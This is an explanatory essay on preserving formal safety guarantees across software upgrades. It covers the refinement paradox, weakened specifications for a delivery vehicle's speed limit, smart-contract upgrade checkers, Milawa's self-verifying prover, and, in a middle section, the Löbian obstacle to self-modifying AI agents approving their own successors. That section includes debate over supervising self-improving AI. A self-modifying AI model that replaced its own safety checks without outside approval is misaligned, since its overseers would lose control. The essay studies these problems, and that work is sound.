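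print b
```

Anyone who sees the output learns nothing about h, because both outputs are possible whatever h is. Suppose a programmer replaces the first line with b := h. This is a valid refinement, since h is always 0 or 1 and the specification allows either value, but the program now prints the secret h.

| Secret h | Printed value | Possible before | Possible after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
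| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Each remaining execution was acceptable before. The secret leaks because the other two are gone, which can't be detected by examining a single execution. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of executions a hyperproperty. Guarantees about averages can fail in the same way. If a core responds in 0.1 seconds on half its runs and 0.3 seconds on the rest, its average is 0.2 seconds. An upgrade that always takes 0.3 seconds raises the average to 0.3 without introducing any new execution.

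The problem is commonly called the refinement paradox (*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, 2009). Computer scientists have known about it since at least 1989, according to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011).

The usual remedy is to leave no open choice that an outsider can observe. Clarkson and Schneider show that if public output depends only on public input, a condition called observational determinism, no refinement can make it depend on the secret. seL4's confidentiality proof relies on a similar condition, so its developers had to settle choices in the abstract specification that they could otherwise have left open.

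Programs that run at the same time make this harder, because one can observe another halfway through an operation. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a function that sends messages. Both refine the same specification, but one tells the sender when the receiver's queue is full. The receiver can therefore signal to the sender by filling and emptying its queue, even if the security policy forbids it to send anything. To prevent this, the paper adds a condition to the refinement proof that whenever a step of the code changes what another program can observe, a matching step in the specification must do so too, and the policy must treat both steps alike. In two case studies, the condition added little work and exposed two leaks in a standard for aircraft operating systems. The condition doesn't cover leaks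 through timing.

### Raising a speed limit from 10 to 15

Suppose a core limits a delivery vehicle to 10 metres a second, and the owner wants to allow 15 on roads with a special marking. As in the car, the vehicle's brakes slow it at 8 metres per second squared, and the core checks ten times a second.

The old specification is v ≤ 10. The new one is v ≤ 10, or v ≤ 15 if the road is marked. The new specification isn't a refinement of the old one, because it permits driving at 12 on a marked road, which the old one forbids. Better proof tools won't help, since the owner is asking for that behavior.

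| | |
| --- | --- |
| Old guarantee | The speed never exceeds 10 |
| What the engineers can keep | The speed never exceeds 10 on unmarked roads |
| What they give up | The limit of 10 on marked roads |
| New assumption | The sensor reports a marking only if the marked road continues for at least 10 metres |

On a journey that never touches a marked road, both specifications permit the same behaviour, so every earlier guarantee about single journeys still holds for that journey.

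On marked roads, the engineers also lose every guarantee that depended on the old speed limit. At 10 metres a second, the vehicle needs up to 7.25 metres to stop, including the 1 metre it may travel before the next check, so an obstacle sensor with a range of 10 metres is enough. At 15 metres a second, it needs about 15.6 metres, and the same sensor detects a parked car too late. The proof that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle therefore fails on marked roads, although nobody changed the sensor or its software.

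The new assumption is necessary because the core can detect road markings only through a sensor, which can be wrong. If the sensor misses a marking, the vehicle just drives more slowly than it needs to, but if it mistakes an advertisement for a marking, the vehicle breaks the part of the guarantee that the engineers meant to keep.

The sensor must also look at least 9.3 metres ahead, because the vehicle may travel 1.5 metres before the next check and then needs 7.8 metres to slow from 15 to 10. If the sensor reported only the marking under the vehicle, the core would start braking after the marked road had ended. Anyone who painted a marking could now raise the speed limit, so the guarantee also depends on the people who maintain the markings.

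### Converting stored data

A new core often has to take over data that the old one stored. Let I1 be the old core's invariant, I2 the new core's, and m the function that converts an old stored state into a new one. The engineers must prove that, for every state s,

I1(s) → I2(m(s))

In words, every state that satisfies the old invariant must turn into one that satisfies the new invariant.

Suppose the old core stores its target speed s as a whole number of metres per second, with the invariant s ≤ 10. The new core stores the target in tenths of a metre per second, along with a flag for whether the sensor reports a marking. Its invariant allows a target of at most 100, or at most 150 if the flag is on. The conversion multiplies s by 10 and leaves the flag off. Since s ≤ 10 implies 10s ≤ 100, the converted state satisfies the new invariant.

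The conversion from the old core's state to the new one's has to work for every state the old invariant allows, including rare ones. If the old core could store 100 fault reports and the new one has room for 64, a conversion that just copies the reports will work on most vehicles but fail on any with more than 64 reports.

A conversion can meet this obligation and still be wrong. If the programmer forgets to multiply by 10, a target of 10 metres a second becomes 1 metre a second, which still satisfies the new invariant. The engineers should therefore also prove that the new state means the same as the old one, for example by translating it back and comparing it with the original.

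Going back to the old core requires a conversion in the other direction, which may not exist. The old core has no legal state for a target speed of 15, so the vehicle has to slow down before anyone can restore the old core.

### A service that checks upgrades automatically

Developers of smart contracts have automated some of these checks. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, where it manages money or other digital assets. On Ethereum, the best-known platform for them, a contract's code can't be changed after it is created. Developers work around this with a proxy, a permanent contract that holds the data and forwards every call to a second contract containing the code. To upgrade, they change the forwarding address, which ordinarily needs only an authorized person's approval.

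Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Specification is Law*, give control of that address to a service they call the trusted deployer.

1. A developer submits a contract together with a formal specification.
2. The deployer runs solc-verify, an automatic program verifier. If the code satisfies the specification, the deployer creates the contract and stores the specification permanently.
3. To upgrade, the contract's creator submits new code, which the deployer checks against the stored specification.
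4. If the code passes, the deployer points the proxy to it.

The team tried the verifier on past versions of real contracts from public projects. Antonino (2023) reports the totals for three Ethereum standards.

| Standard | What it covers | Versions checked | Versions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERC20 | Interchangeable tokens | 32 | 8, one of them because the check was inconclusive |
| ERC1155 | Several kinds of token in one contract | 18 | 5 |
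| ERC3156 | Very short loans | 18 | 7 |

Each ERC20 version that passed took less than 10 seconds. The 29% rejection rate is surprisingly high for published code, but the sample is small and the failures are clustered, with all five ERC1155 failures coming from one project.

Antonino and colleagues also checked 30 successive versions of one project's ERC20 token, dated from December 2017 to October 2019. They found an error in the first four, all from the same day, and reported none in the rest. One specification therefore covered nearly two years of code changes. Most specifications are probably less stable than ERC20, which is a published standard.

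One rejected version came from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Under ERC20, an owner can set an allowance that another account may spend, and the specification required each transfer to reduce it. Uniswap's code did not reduce the allowance if it equalled the largest number the contract could store. Antonino and colleagues classify this as an error, but token developers often use that number to mean "unlimited", so the specification may have been too strict. A deployer that could never change the specification would have to reject Uniswap's version permanently, even if the specification was wrong.

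The system has other limits. The verifier checks source code, while Ethereum runs compiled bytecode. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) addresses this gap by proving that deployed bytecode refines a contract's specification. The deployer also checks only what is true when a function finishes successfully, so a contract whose withdrawal function always failed would apparently pass, even though customers couldn't use it to get their money out. Antonino and colleagues also assume that the deployer is honest. They planned to run it in protected hardware, but someone would still have to approve changes to it.

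*Safe evolution of smart contracts*, by Sampaio, Antonino and colleagues, lets the specification change too, provided that the new one refines the old one. The developer supplies a function that converts the stored data and another that relates the two representations. The brief published results list four faulty versions that the extended system caught. The system can't yet handle contracts with loops.

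Even this version would reject the higher speed limit. Under a rule that accepts only refinements, an upgrade can add guarantees but never remove one. That protects users from a developer who wants to weaken the specification, but it also makes an overly strict one permanent.

### Comparing the two versions directly

Engineers can sometimes do without a complete specification by proving how the new program differs from the old one. In regression verification, a tool tries to prove that both versions give the same output for the same input whenever both finish. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes related methods that examine only the parts of a program that a change affects. *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) reuses earlier results about procedures whose text hasn't changed. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses a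 language model to infer the contracts needed to compare the two versions.

For the delivery vehicle, engineers could use the tool to prove that the two cores behave identically whenever the sensor reports no marking. This would catch accidental changes, including changes to behaviour that the specification left out.

An update that corrects a mistake should not be equivalent to the old version. Antonino and colleagues describe a tool for patching smart contracts that replays a contract's past transactions on the repaired version. If thieves have already exploited the flaw, the two versions must produce different results for the theft, so the user has to review the differences and decide which are intended.

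### How regulators deal with changes

Aviation regulators ask manufacturers for a change-impact analysis. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the analysis should cover both the parts of the software that engineers modified and the parts that the change affects. It must also identify the work needed to show that the aircraft is still safe. For the delivery vehicle, such an analysis should lead engineers to the obstacle sensor.

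According to a draft FAA circular (2009), whether a design change is classified as minor or major determines how it is approved and how involved the agency is. A report by the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA, 2022) divides major changes into three grades.

A proof checker can do part of an impact analysis thoroughly. If engineers weaken the specification and rerun all the proofs, the ones that relied on the lost guarantee fail. Repairing them may take much longer than finding them, as with seL4's mixed-criticality version. But some people rely on a guarantee without writing a proof. A city may have let the vehicle into a pedestrian area because it couldn't go faster than 10, and the proof repository has no record of that.

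The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI seek authorisation for some future changes in advance, by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that other changes can still require one.

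A safety core's first specification could leave room in the same way. It might require that the speed never exceed 15, and never exceed 10 until the owner has tested the marking sensor on 1,000 kilometres of road. The later increase would then satisfy the original specification. But from the first day, nobody could rely on a permanent limit of 10. The FDA's plans also depend on tests and review rather than the proof a refinement check would require, so they can cover changes to a neural network that nobody knows how to specify exactly.

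### Who decides to weaken a promise

A proof can show that the higher speed limit breaks the old guarantee, but not whether faster deliveries are worth the extra danger to pedestrians. That depends on how large the danger is, which we need evidence from real roads to estimate, and on how much weight each group's interests deserve.

Engineers could try to avoid the choice by adopting a broader specification, such as "the vehicle injures fewer than one person in ten million kilometres", and proving that both speed limits satisfy it. Somebody would still have to choose the acceptable injury rate. The proof would also need assumptions about how people behave around faster vehicles, which could be wrong.

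Whoever holds update authority under the core's approval rules formally decides whether to give up a guarantee. Those people may not be the ones who lose its protection. The owner gains from faster deliveries, while a pedestrian who is put at risk has no signing key. The approval rules can also change, as when a revised order replaced the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) in 2018.

It would be reasonable to let the proof checker sort specification changes. A new specification that refines the old one could go through ordinary approval. Any other change would need more signatures, including some from people who relied on the old guarantees, and the signers would receive a list of the guarantees that no longer hold. Developers then couldn't get a weaker specification approved as a routine update just by calling it one. Secrecy guarantees would need a separate check in both cases.

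## The Löbian obstacle: why a reasoner cannot prove an equal successor sound

When seL4's maintainers change the kernel, the logic used to check the change stays the same. A core that improved itself without human help might also have to change the logic that determines which proofs it accepts. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studies a simple version of this problem. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors built on the same principles as itself, and those successors do the same, like identical tiles covering a floor.

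### An agent that acts only on proof

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Agent 1 drives the car and takes an action a only after finding a proof in T of safe(a), the statement "if the agent does a, the car doesn't hit the wall".

One possible action is to build Agent 2, which thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same theory, and give it the controls. Agent 1 may do this only if it can prove that doing so is safe. It could try to work out everything Agent 2 will ever do and prove each act safe, but an agent capable of that would have little use for Agent 2. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require a general argument that doesn't predict particular acts:

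1. Agent 2 does something only if it has found a proof in T that the act is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything Agent 2 does is safe.

Agent 1 can establish step 1 by examining Agent 2's program, which is ordinary verification. But it also has to prove step 2 in T, and it can't, even though the people who built it presumably believe step 2. As Benja Fallenstein points out in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), they would otherwise have chosen another theory.

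### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

The symbol □φ means "φ is provable in T". A proof is a finite text, so it can be stored as a number, like any computer file. "The number n encodes a proof of φ" is then a statement about arithmetic, so a theory of numbers can express claims about its own proofs.

| Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| φ | The claim itself, such as "27 metres is enough to stop" |
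| □φ | A proof of that claim exists in T |
| □φ → φ | If a proof of the claim exists in T, the claim is true |

The last formula means that T is sound for one claim. Agent 1 needs such a formula for every claim of the form safe(b), where b is any act available to Agent 2.

A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem: if a theory T is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program could list, then T doesn't prove ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent.

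Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. For any such theory and any sentence φ:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

This means that T can prove itself sound about a claim only when it can prove the claim itself. For any other claim, T can't prove the statement "if T proves this claim, then the claim is true".

### Deriving Löb's theorem

The derivation uses three facts about provability.

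- Fact A: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation.
- Fact B: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, joining them gives a proof of ψ.
- Fact C: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is fact A again, but proved inside T.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel found a way to construct such sentences, and for any φ his method gives an L for which T proves

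L ↔ (□L → φ)

In words, L means "if this sentence is provable in T, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), which is one direction of the definition of L.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → φ)), by fact A.
3. T proves □L → □(□L → φ), by fact B.
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), by fact B again.
5. T proves □L → □□L, by fact C.
6. T proves □L → □φ, from steps 4 and 5.
7. T proves □L → φ, from step 6 and the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.
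8. T proves L, because step 7 is what L means.
9. T proves □L, by fact A.
10. T proves φ, from steps 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at step 7, and the earlier steps hold for any φ, true or false. For example, φ could be "a car at 20 metres a second can stop within 1 metre". If T proved that this claim is true if T proves it, the ten steps would give a proof of the claim without using any facts about cars.

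Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. Since ⊥ is false, □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that the theory is consistent. So a theory that proves its own consistency proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. A theory that proves its own soundness for every sentence also proves □⊥ → ⊥, so it is inconsistent too.

If T proved □safe(b) → safe(b) for every act b, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove safe(b) for every act b. Agent 1 could approve its equal in this way, but it would also approve every act, including driving into the wall at full speed.

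The argument uses little that is specific to arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reads □ as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The standard logics of knowledge include □φ → φ, because nobody can know something false, and the standard logic of belief assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent. Both also include counterparts of facts A, B and C. Once the agent can form sentences like L, these logics become inconsistent. The paper concludes that they are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, although most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of them.

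### Each successor has to be weaker

A theory can prove a weaker theory sound, which suggests giving Agent 1 a stronger theory than it needs. Let T0 be the weakest theory in which an agent can still do its job. T1 consists of T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 extends T1 in the same way, and T3 extends T2. If the axioms of T0 are true, all four theories are sound.

| Agent | Theory it uses | Strongest of these theories it can prove sound | Successor it can approve |
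| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T3 | T2 | Agent 2, using T2 |
| 2 | T2 | T1 | Agent 3, using T1 |
| 3 | T1 | T0 | Agent 4, using T0 |
| 4 | T0 | None | None of its kind |

Agent 1 doesn't have to think about Agents 3 and 4. Building Agent 3 is one of the things Agent 2 might do, and Agent 2 will do it only with a proof in T2 that it is safe. Agent 1 has already proved that such proofs are right.

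Agent 4 can drive the car as well as ever. But it can't approve another agent that uses T0, since T0 doesn't prove itself sound, and an agent using a weaker theory couldn't do the job.

With a million steps instead of three, Agent 1,000,001 is in the same position. Having infinitely many theories doesn't help either. Suppose Agent 1 uses a theory that contains T0, T1, T2 and so on. This combined theory can prove each of them sound but can't prove itself sound, so Agent 1 has to choose one of them for Agent 2. Whether it chooses T5 or T5,000,000, the number is finite, and each later agent has to use a lower-numbered theory until one is left with T0.

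Logicians can add more theories above the infinite one and number them with ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. However, any sequence of ordinals that keeps decreasing ends after finitely many steps, so the designer can postpone the last agent for as long as they like but can't avoid having one.

The agents also lose the ability to prove some theorems as their theories get weaker. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones according to a fixed rule, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any given height, but not for all hydras at once. If T0 is Peano arithmetic, Agent 3 can prove the general result and Agent 4 can't. A braking system probably wouldn't need that result, and a designer could start with a theory so far above T0 that no real series of upgrades would reach it. But every new version must still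 have a weaker logic than the one before, which is odd for self-improvement.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the same descent in terms of consistency. Each agent must prove that its successor's theory is consistent, because an agent with an inconsistent theory could prove that any action achieves its goal. According to the book, an agent can prove this only if its successor's theory is weaker than its own.

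Agent 1 has to prove its successor's theory sound, not just consistent, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Since a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" doesn't create a contradiction. An agent using the enlarged theory could prove that a program searching for a contradiction in T will eventually find one and stop. It might then plan to brake when the program stops, and so never brake.

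### Which safety cores the obstacle affects

The obstacle applies to a core that accepts a replacement because of a general proof that the replacement's reasoning is sound. Most ways of approving a change don't involve such a proof.

| What the core checks | Does the obstacle apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A signature on the new core | No, because the core proves nothing about the new version |
| A proof that a new braking program meets a fixed specification | No, because the braking program doesn't act on proofs of its own |
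| A proof of each separate action proposed by the untrusted part | No, because the core has every proof in front of it |
| A general proof that whatever the new core proves is true | Yes, if the new core's theory is at least as strong as the old one's |

A core that checks signatures leaves the judgement to the keyholders. They may have good reasons to believe T is sound, such as long experience with it, even though nobody can turn those reasons into a proof in T.

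A core can avoid the Löbian obstacle by checking actions one at a time. An untrusted planner might propose accelerating to 12 metres a second for two seconds and attach a proof that this is safe. The core permits the action if the proof is valid. It never needs the formula □φ → φ, because it doesn't rely on proofs it hasn't checked. As in Simplex, the planner can change freely while the checker stays the same. Nik Weaver suggests a similar restriction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). If a second agent may only think, and the first does all the acting, the problem reduces to one that his methods can handle. He adds that for a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may change.

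One participant in the online discussions of the problem imagined a robot that bakes cakes next to a button that kills a puppy. A carefully checked safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. Suppose the planner proposes to replace a slow sorting routine in the robot's code with a faster one. The module could approve this by proving that both routines always produce the same list, and Löb's theorem would not get in the way. The theorem would become an obstacle if the planner proposed a new safety module that acted on its own proofs, in the same theory as the current module's or a stronger one.

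### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

In systems that engineers build, such as seL4, an institution or a fixed logic outside the system approves changes. Someone could object that a self-improving system can be run the same way, so that no reasoner has to certify an equal successor.

A commenter on the tiling draft suggested how Agent 1 might do this by itself. It would prove that Agent 2 acts only on proofs in T and will impose the same two conditions on any successor, instead of proving that Agent 2's acts are safe. These are facts about Agent 2's program, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T from proving them. An outside observer who believes T is sound can then conclude, by induction, that every later agent is safe too. The commenter noted the drawback that no successor could adopt a better logic.

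This seems adequate for a safety core whose owners only want it to obey a rule. But Agent 1 would be following the commenter's rule without being able to prove that doing so keeps the car away from the wall. MIRI's researchers were looking for conditions under which an agent could believe that its own operation would lead to good outcomes, which they considered more or less necessary for sane behaviour.

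Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought the researchers were trying to rescue a naive strategy. He argued in a forum exchange with Fallenstein that a system could require a proof of safety for every change to itself and choose changes that were easy to prove safe. Existing program-analysis tools can do this for fairly complex software.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work started from requiring a proof for every change. Steinhardt considered the plan safe because he believed that a change with a proof of safety is safe. The first AI would need the same inference to approve the second, as would each later AI to approve its successor. Nobody could examine the millionth AI's design in advance, because a much more capable machine would have produced it. At the start, the only argument for its safety would be that the 999,999th AI builds only safe successors because its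 own builder did too. Existing tools can track a variable as it counts down to show that a particular loop ends, but Fallenstein didn't see how to extend them to a program that will design programs nobody has thought of yet.

Steinhardt doubted that human reasoning should run into the obstacle, and he asked for concrete examples. Fallenstein could offer only simple models of agents that use logic. She said she couldn't describe a real self-rewriting AI that runs into the problem because she couldn't describe a real general AI of any kind. That is a fair answer, but the case for the obstacle's practical relevance still rests on a prediction about how such systems would work.

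Fallenstein told MIRI that realistic AI would reason mostly with probabilities, but predicted that it would need proofs to be certain enough of keeping the same goals through billions of rewrites. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success. Testing can't establish a risk that low, especially for an AI that has become far more capable than anything its designers can simulate. Machine-checked proof was the only method Fallenstein knew that could. When Yudkowsky presented the draft, he made the related point that if the axioms are true, a proof doesn't add an independent chance of failure at each step, so the risks don't accumulate.

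On the website Arbital, Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the draft, argued in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that there would be far fewer rewrites. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then it would have superseded the original designers' work. He therefore thought in terms of "tens" of changes instead of billions. For a 99% chance that all ten changes succeed, each can carry a risk of failure of about one in a thousand.

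That is about 100 million times less demanding, and Christiano thought ordinary methods could reach it. An old version can watch its successor at work. The most worrying errors are also unusual, because they must leave the program working almost exactly as intended while changing its goal. He thought it unlikely that one unforeseen situation would defeat several different supervisory systems at once. This last argument now looks weaker than the others, because language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

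Christiano also questioned whether a capable reasoner needs a proof of its own soundness. People trust their own judgement, to the extent that they do, because of its track record. He would have an AI treat its own conclusions like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence but open to revision if further evidence contradicts them. An AI as good at this as people are could estimate how much good a successor would do, as it estimates anything else, and could take over the problem from its designers.

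Fallenstein doubted that careful human reasoning would be enough even for a human. People change their opinions, but they have never redesigned their own brains. Someone who tried to do so repeatedly while keeping the same values would probably fail, or would succeed by having a computer check formal proofs of each change.

The disagreement is partly about which changes count as self-modification. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a graduate student objected that nearly all learning is a form of self-modification, and that existing AI programs do it constantly. Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly, for an agent that deliberately edits its own basic algorithms. Fallenstein made a similar distinction, suggesting that an AI might rely on experience to improve its image recognition, where it can recover from a mistake, but probably not to change the code that checks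 future rewrites.

That line is close to the one between the untrusted part of a Simplex system and its safety core. The untrusted part may well change billions of times, but those changes don't need a proof. If people replace the core a few dozen times over a product's life, Christiano's estimate is more relevant, and the obstacle matters little. It would matter much more for a core that had to keep revising its own standards of proof after people had stopped checking them.

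Reasoning with probabilities may also change the problem. Fallenstein expected some form of it to persist, because simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning run into similar paradoxes of self-reference. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason probabilistically. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

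## Proof checkers that verify their own replacements

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a working program that starts with a small proof checker and replaces it ten times. Before each replacement, the current checker must accept a proof that the new one can be trusted. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the replacements make checking faster without making any new theorems provable.

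A checker that accepts only the basic rules of logic can be short enough for people to judge by reading it, but its proofs are too long for serious work. A powerful theorem prover takes large steps automatically, but its code is too complicated to judge by reading. Davis compares having a prover certify itself to asking someone whether they ever lie. He also lists reasoning errors that developers fixed between 1998 and 2009 in 17 releases of ACL2, the prover that Milawa imitates.

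### The proof required at each switch

Milawa's first checker, Level 1, is about 800 lines of Lisp. It has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", so a proof has to get there in two steps:

1. Write down "not A or A", which Level 1 always allows.
2. Combine this with "A or B" to get "B or A". (If A is false, the given statement supplies B. If A is true, A holds anyway.)

Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. One of them replaces 126 Level 1 steps. To justify the shortcuts, Davis wrote functions that expand each one into Level 1 steps and proved that the expansion is always a valid proof with the right conclusion.

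Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call the resulting statement the fidelity claim. Simplified, it is:

If the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then Level 1 accepts some p as a proof of φ.

Milawa's switch command installs a new checker only if the current one has already accepted a proof that the new checker accepts only formulas provable in the original logic. From then on, the new checker checks all proofs, including the proof for the next switch.

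The proof about each new checker relates it to Level 1, not to the checker it replaces. When Level 2 checks the proof about Level 3, it confirms that Level 3 accepts only what Level 1 could prove. Even after ten switches, therefore, the current checker can't accept anything Level 1 couldn't prove, provided that Level 1's logic is sound and the computer runs each checker correctly.

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the computer runs a Lisp program. Milawa's logic and its version of Lisp are so similar that one definition serves as both the function and the program, and the program stops users from redefining its functions. Without this match, a proof about the function would show little about the program that replaces the old checker.

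A checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy the fidelity claim, which protects only against false theorems. Davis and Myreen describe installing such a checker as safe but useless. The installation would also be hard to undo, because the checker could never accept the proof for a better replacement.

### Eleven levels

The table shows what each new level adds and what it took to verify it. Lisp builds its data from pairs, so the number of pairs measures the size of the proofs.

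| Level | What it adds | Theorems proved | Billions of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Simple rearrangements of "and", "or" and "not" | 4,188 | 18.4 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 815 | 8.0 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 991 | 19.1 |
| 5 | Chains of equivalent terms | 1,071 | 9.3 |
| 6 | The main method for splitting a goal into cases | 402 | 3.3 |
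| 7 | Complete case splitting, with tidying up | 749 | 0.9 |
| 8 | Recorded sequences of simplifications | 1,059 | 6.8 |
| 9 | Simplification by rules that always apply | 2,475 | 1.5 |
| 10 | Simplification by rules with conditions | 616 | 60.6 |
| 11 | All the remaining methods, such as induction | 1,169 | 2.7 |

Most of the theorems for Level 2 concern arithmetic, lists and the logic itself, and the later levels reuse them. At Level 11, a single step can apply a series of proof methods.

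Davis couldn't go straight from Level 1 to Level 11, because the proof would have been far too large for his computers. Each level had to add enough to shorten later proofs, but not so much that the current checker couldn't check the proof about it. Even so, one attempt at a proof for Level 6 reached 78 billion pairs. He then hid a troublesome case distinction inside a separate function, which shrank the proof to 0.76 billion.

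He found the proofs with the Level 11 prover itself, before there was any reason to trust it, and translated them into steps that the lower levels could check. A faulty prover might fail to produce a valid proof, but it couldn't make Level 1 accept an invalid one, so the method isn't circular.

Proofs were much faster to check at higher levels. One theorem needed 3.7 billion pairs at Level 1 and took over three hours to check. At Level 2 it needed 441 million pairs and 49 minutes, and at Level 11 only 0.8 million pairs and 13 seconds. For another theorem, the Level 1 proof used up the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory before it was finished.

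The complete set has 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 gigabytes. Davis checked it on four computers with several Lisp systems to guard against faults in any one machine. Eleven runs finished, in times ranging from 19 hours to 13 days. Others crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

### Why Löb's theorem doesn't get in the way

Write □₁φ for "Level 1 accepts some proof of φ" and □₂φ for the same statement about Level 2. The fidelity claim is then

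□₂φ → □₁φ

whereas Agent 1, in the discussion of the Löbian obstacle, needed □φ → φ. Milawa's claim relates two kinds of proof and doesn't say that φ is true. A checker can even prove the claim about an exact copy of itself, since □₁φ → □₁φ is trivial. People take the remaining step, from "Level 1 can prove it" to "it is true", when they read Level 1 and its logic and decide to trust them.

In *Milawa*, a summary of a talk about his student's work, Moore stresses that nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof, because knowing that one exists is enough. The theorem that exhausted the computer's memory still has a Level 1 proof, although writing it out may be impractical. People can prove more with Level 11 in practice, but only because its proofs take less time and memory.

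Trusting Level 1 means trusting that its logic is sound, not just consistent. If its axioms included the false statement that its other axioms are inconsistent, Level 1 could still be consistent, as with theory T earlier. But inconsistent axioms prove everything, so Level 1 could then prove that every claim has a Level 1 proof, and it would approve a checker that accepts anything.

### Upgrades that add an axiom

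Suppose the engineers want to add the axiom "Level 1's theory is consistent", which they already believe because they rely on Level 1. The new checker would accept a one-line proof of that statement. If Milawa's logic is sound, Level 1 can't prove the statement at all, by Gödel's second theorem, so the fidelity claim is false and Milawa can't make the switch. The engineers would have to install the new checker from outside, on their own judgement.

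Milawa therefore accepts upgrades that make it faster but rejects those that make its logic stronger, even when the extra axiom is true. Like the smart-contract deployer that accepts only refinements, it can make an early limitation permanent.

A safety core would probably benefit more from a faster checker than from extra axioms. If the car's core must check a planner's proofs ten times a second, a faster checker lets it approve manoeuvres whose proofs previously took too long to check. Extra axioms would help only if some safe manoeuvre could not be proved safe in the original theory, and it is hard to think of a realistic example.

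### From Level 1 down to machine code

Milawa's switches justify Levels 2 to 11, but not Level 1. Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel (Level 1 and the code that handles commands) follows that logic, and that the Lisp system underneath runs the kernel correctly.

The Lisp system was the hardest part. Ordinary Lisp systems have 15 to 50 megabytes of source code, far more than a proof checker, so Myreen and Davis wrote a small one called Jitawa. It consists of about 8,200 verified machine instructions and a short unverified program that sets aside memory and starts them. Jitawa took five days to run through all of Milawa's levels, about eight times as long as a fast ordinary Lisp system.

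The final theorem is that, for every input, including any sequence of switches to new proof checkers, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only formulas that are true in its logic. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so the five-day run matters as evidence that Milawa does something useful.

The work uncovered two small bugs in the kernel. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to use either to prove something false. But many careful readers had missed both bugs, even though the kernel was meant to be obviously correct. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years.

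HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because its own logic is stronger. This is another instance of the descent from the Löbian obstacle, in which a stronger theory proves a weaker one sound. The proof does not establish that HOL4 itself is sound.

### Verifying a checker for higher-order logic

HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle use versions of higher-order logic, which can make general statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects. Higher-order logic can't prove itself sound, so John Harrison, who created HOL Light, proved two related results. According to Davis and Myreen, he used the logic with an extra axiom to prove the ordinary version consistent, and used the ordinary version to prove the consistency of a version without one axiom, which Davis identifies as the axiom of infinity.

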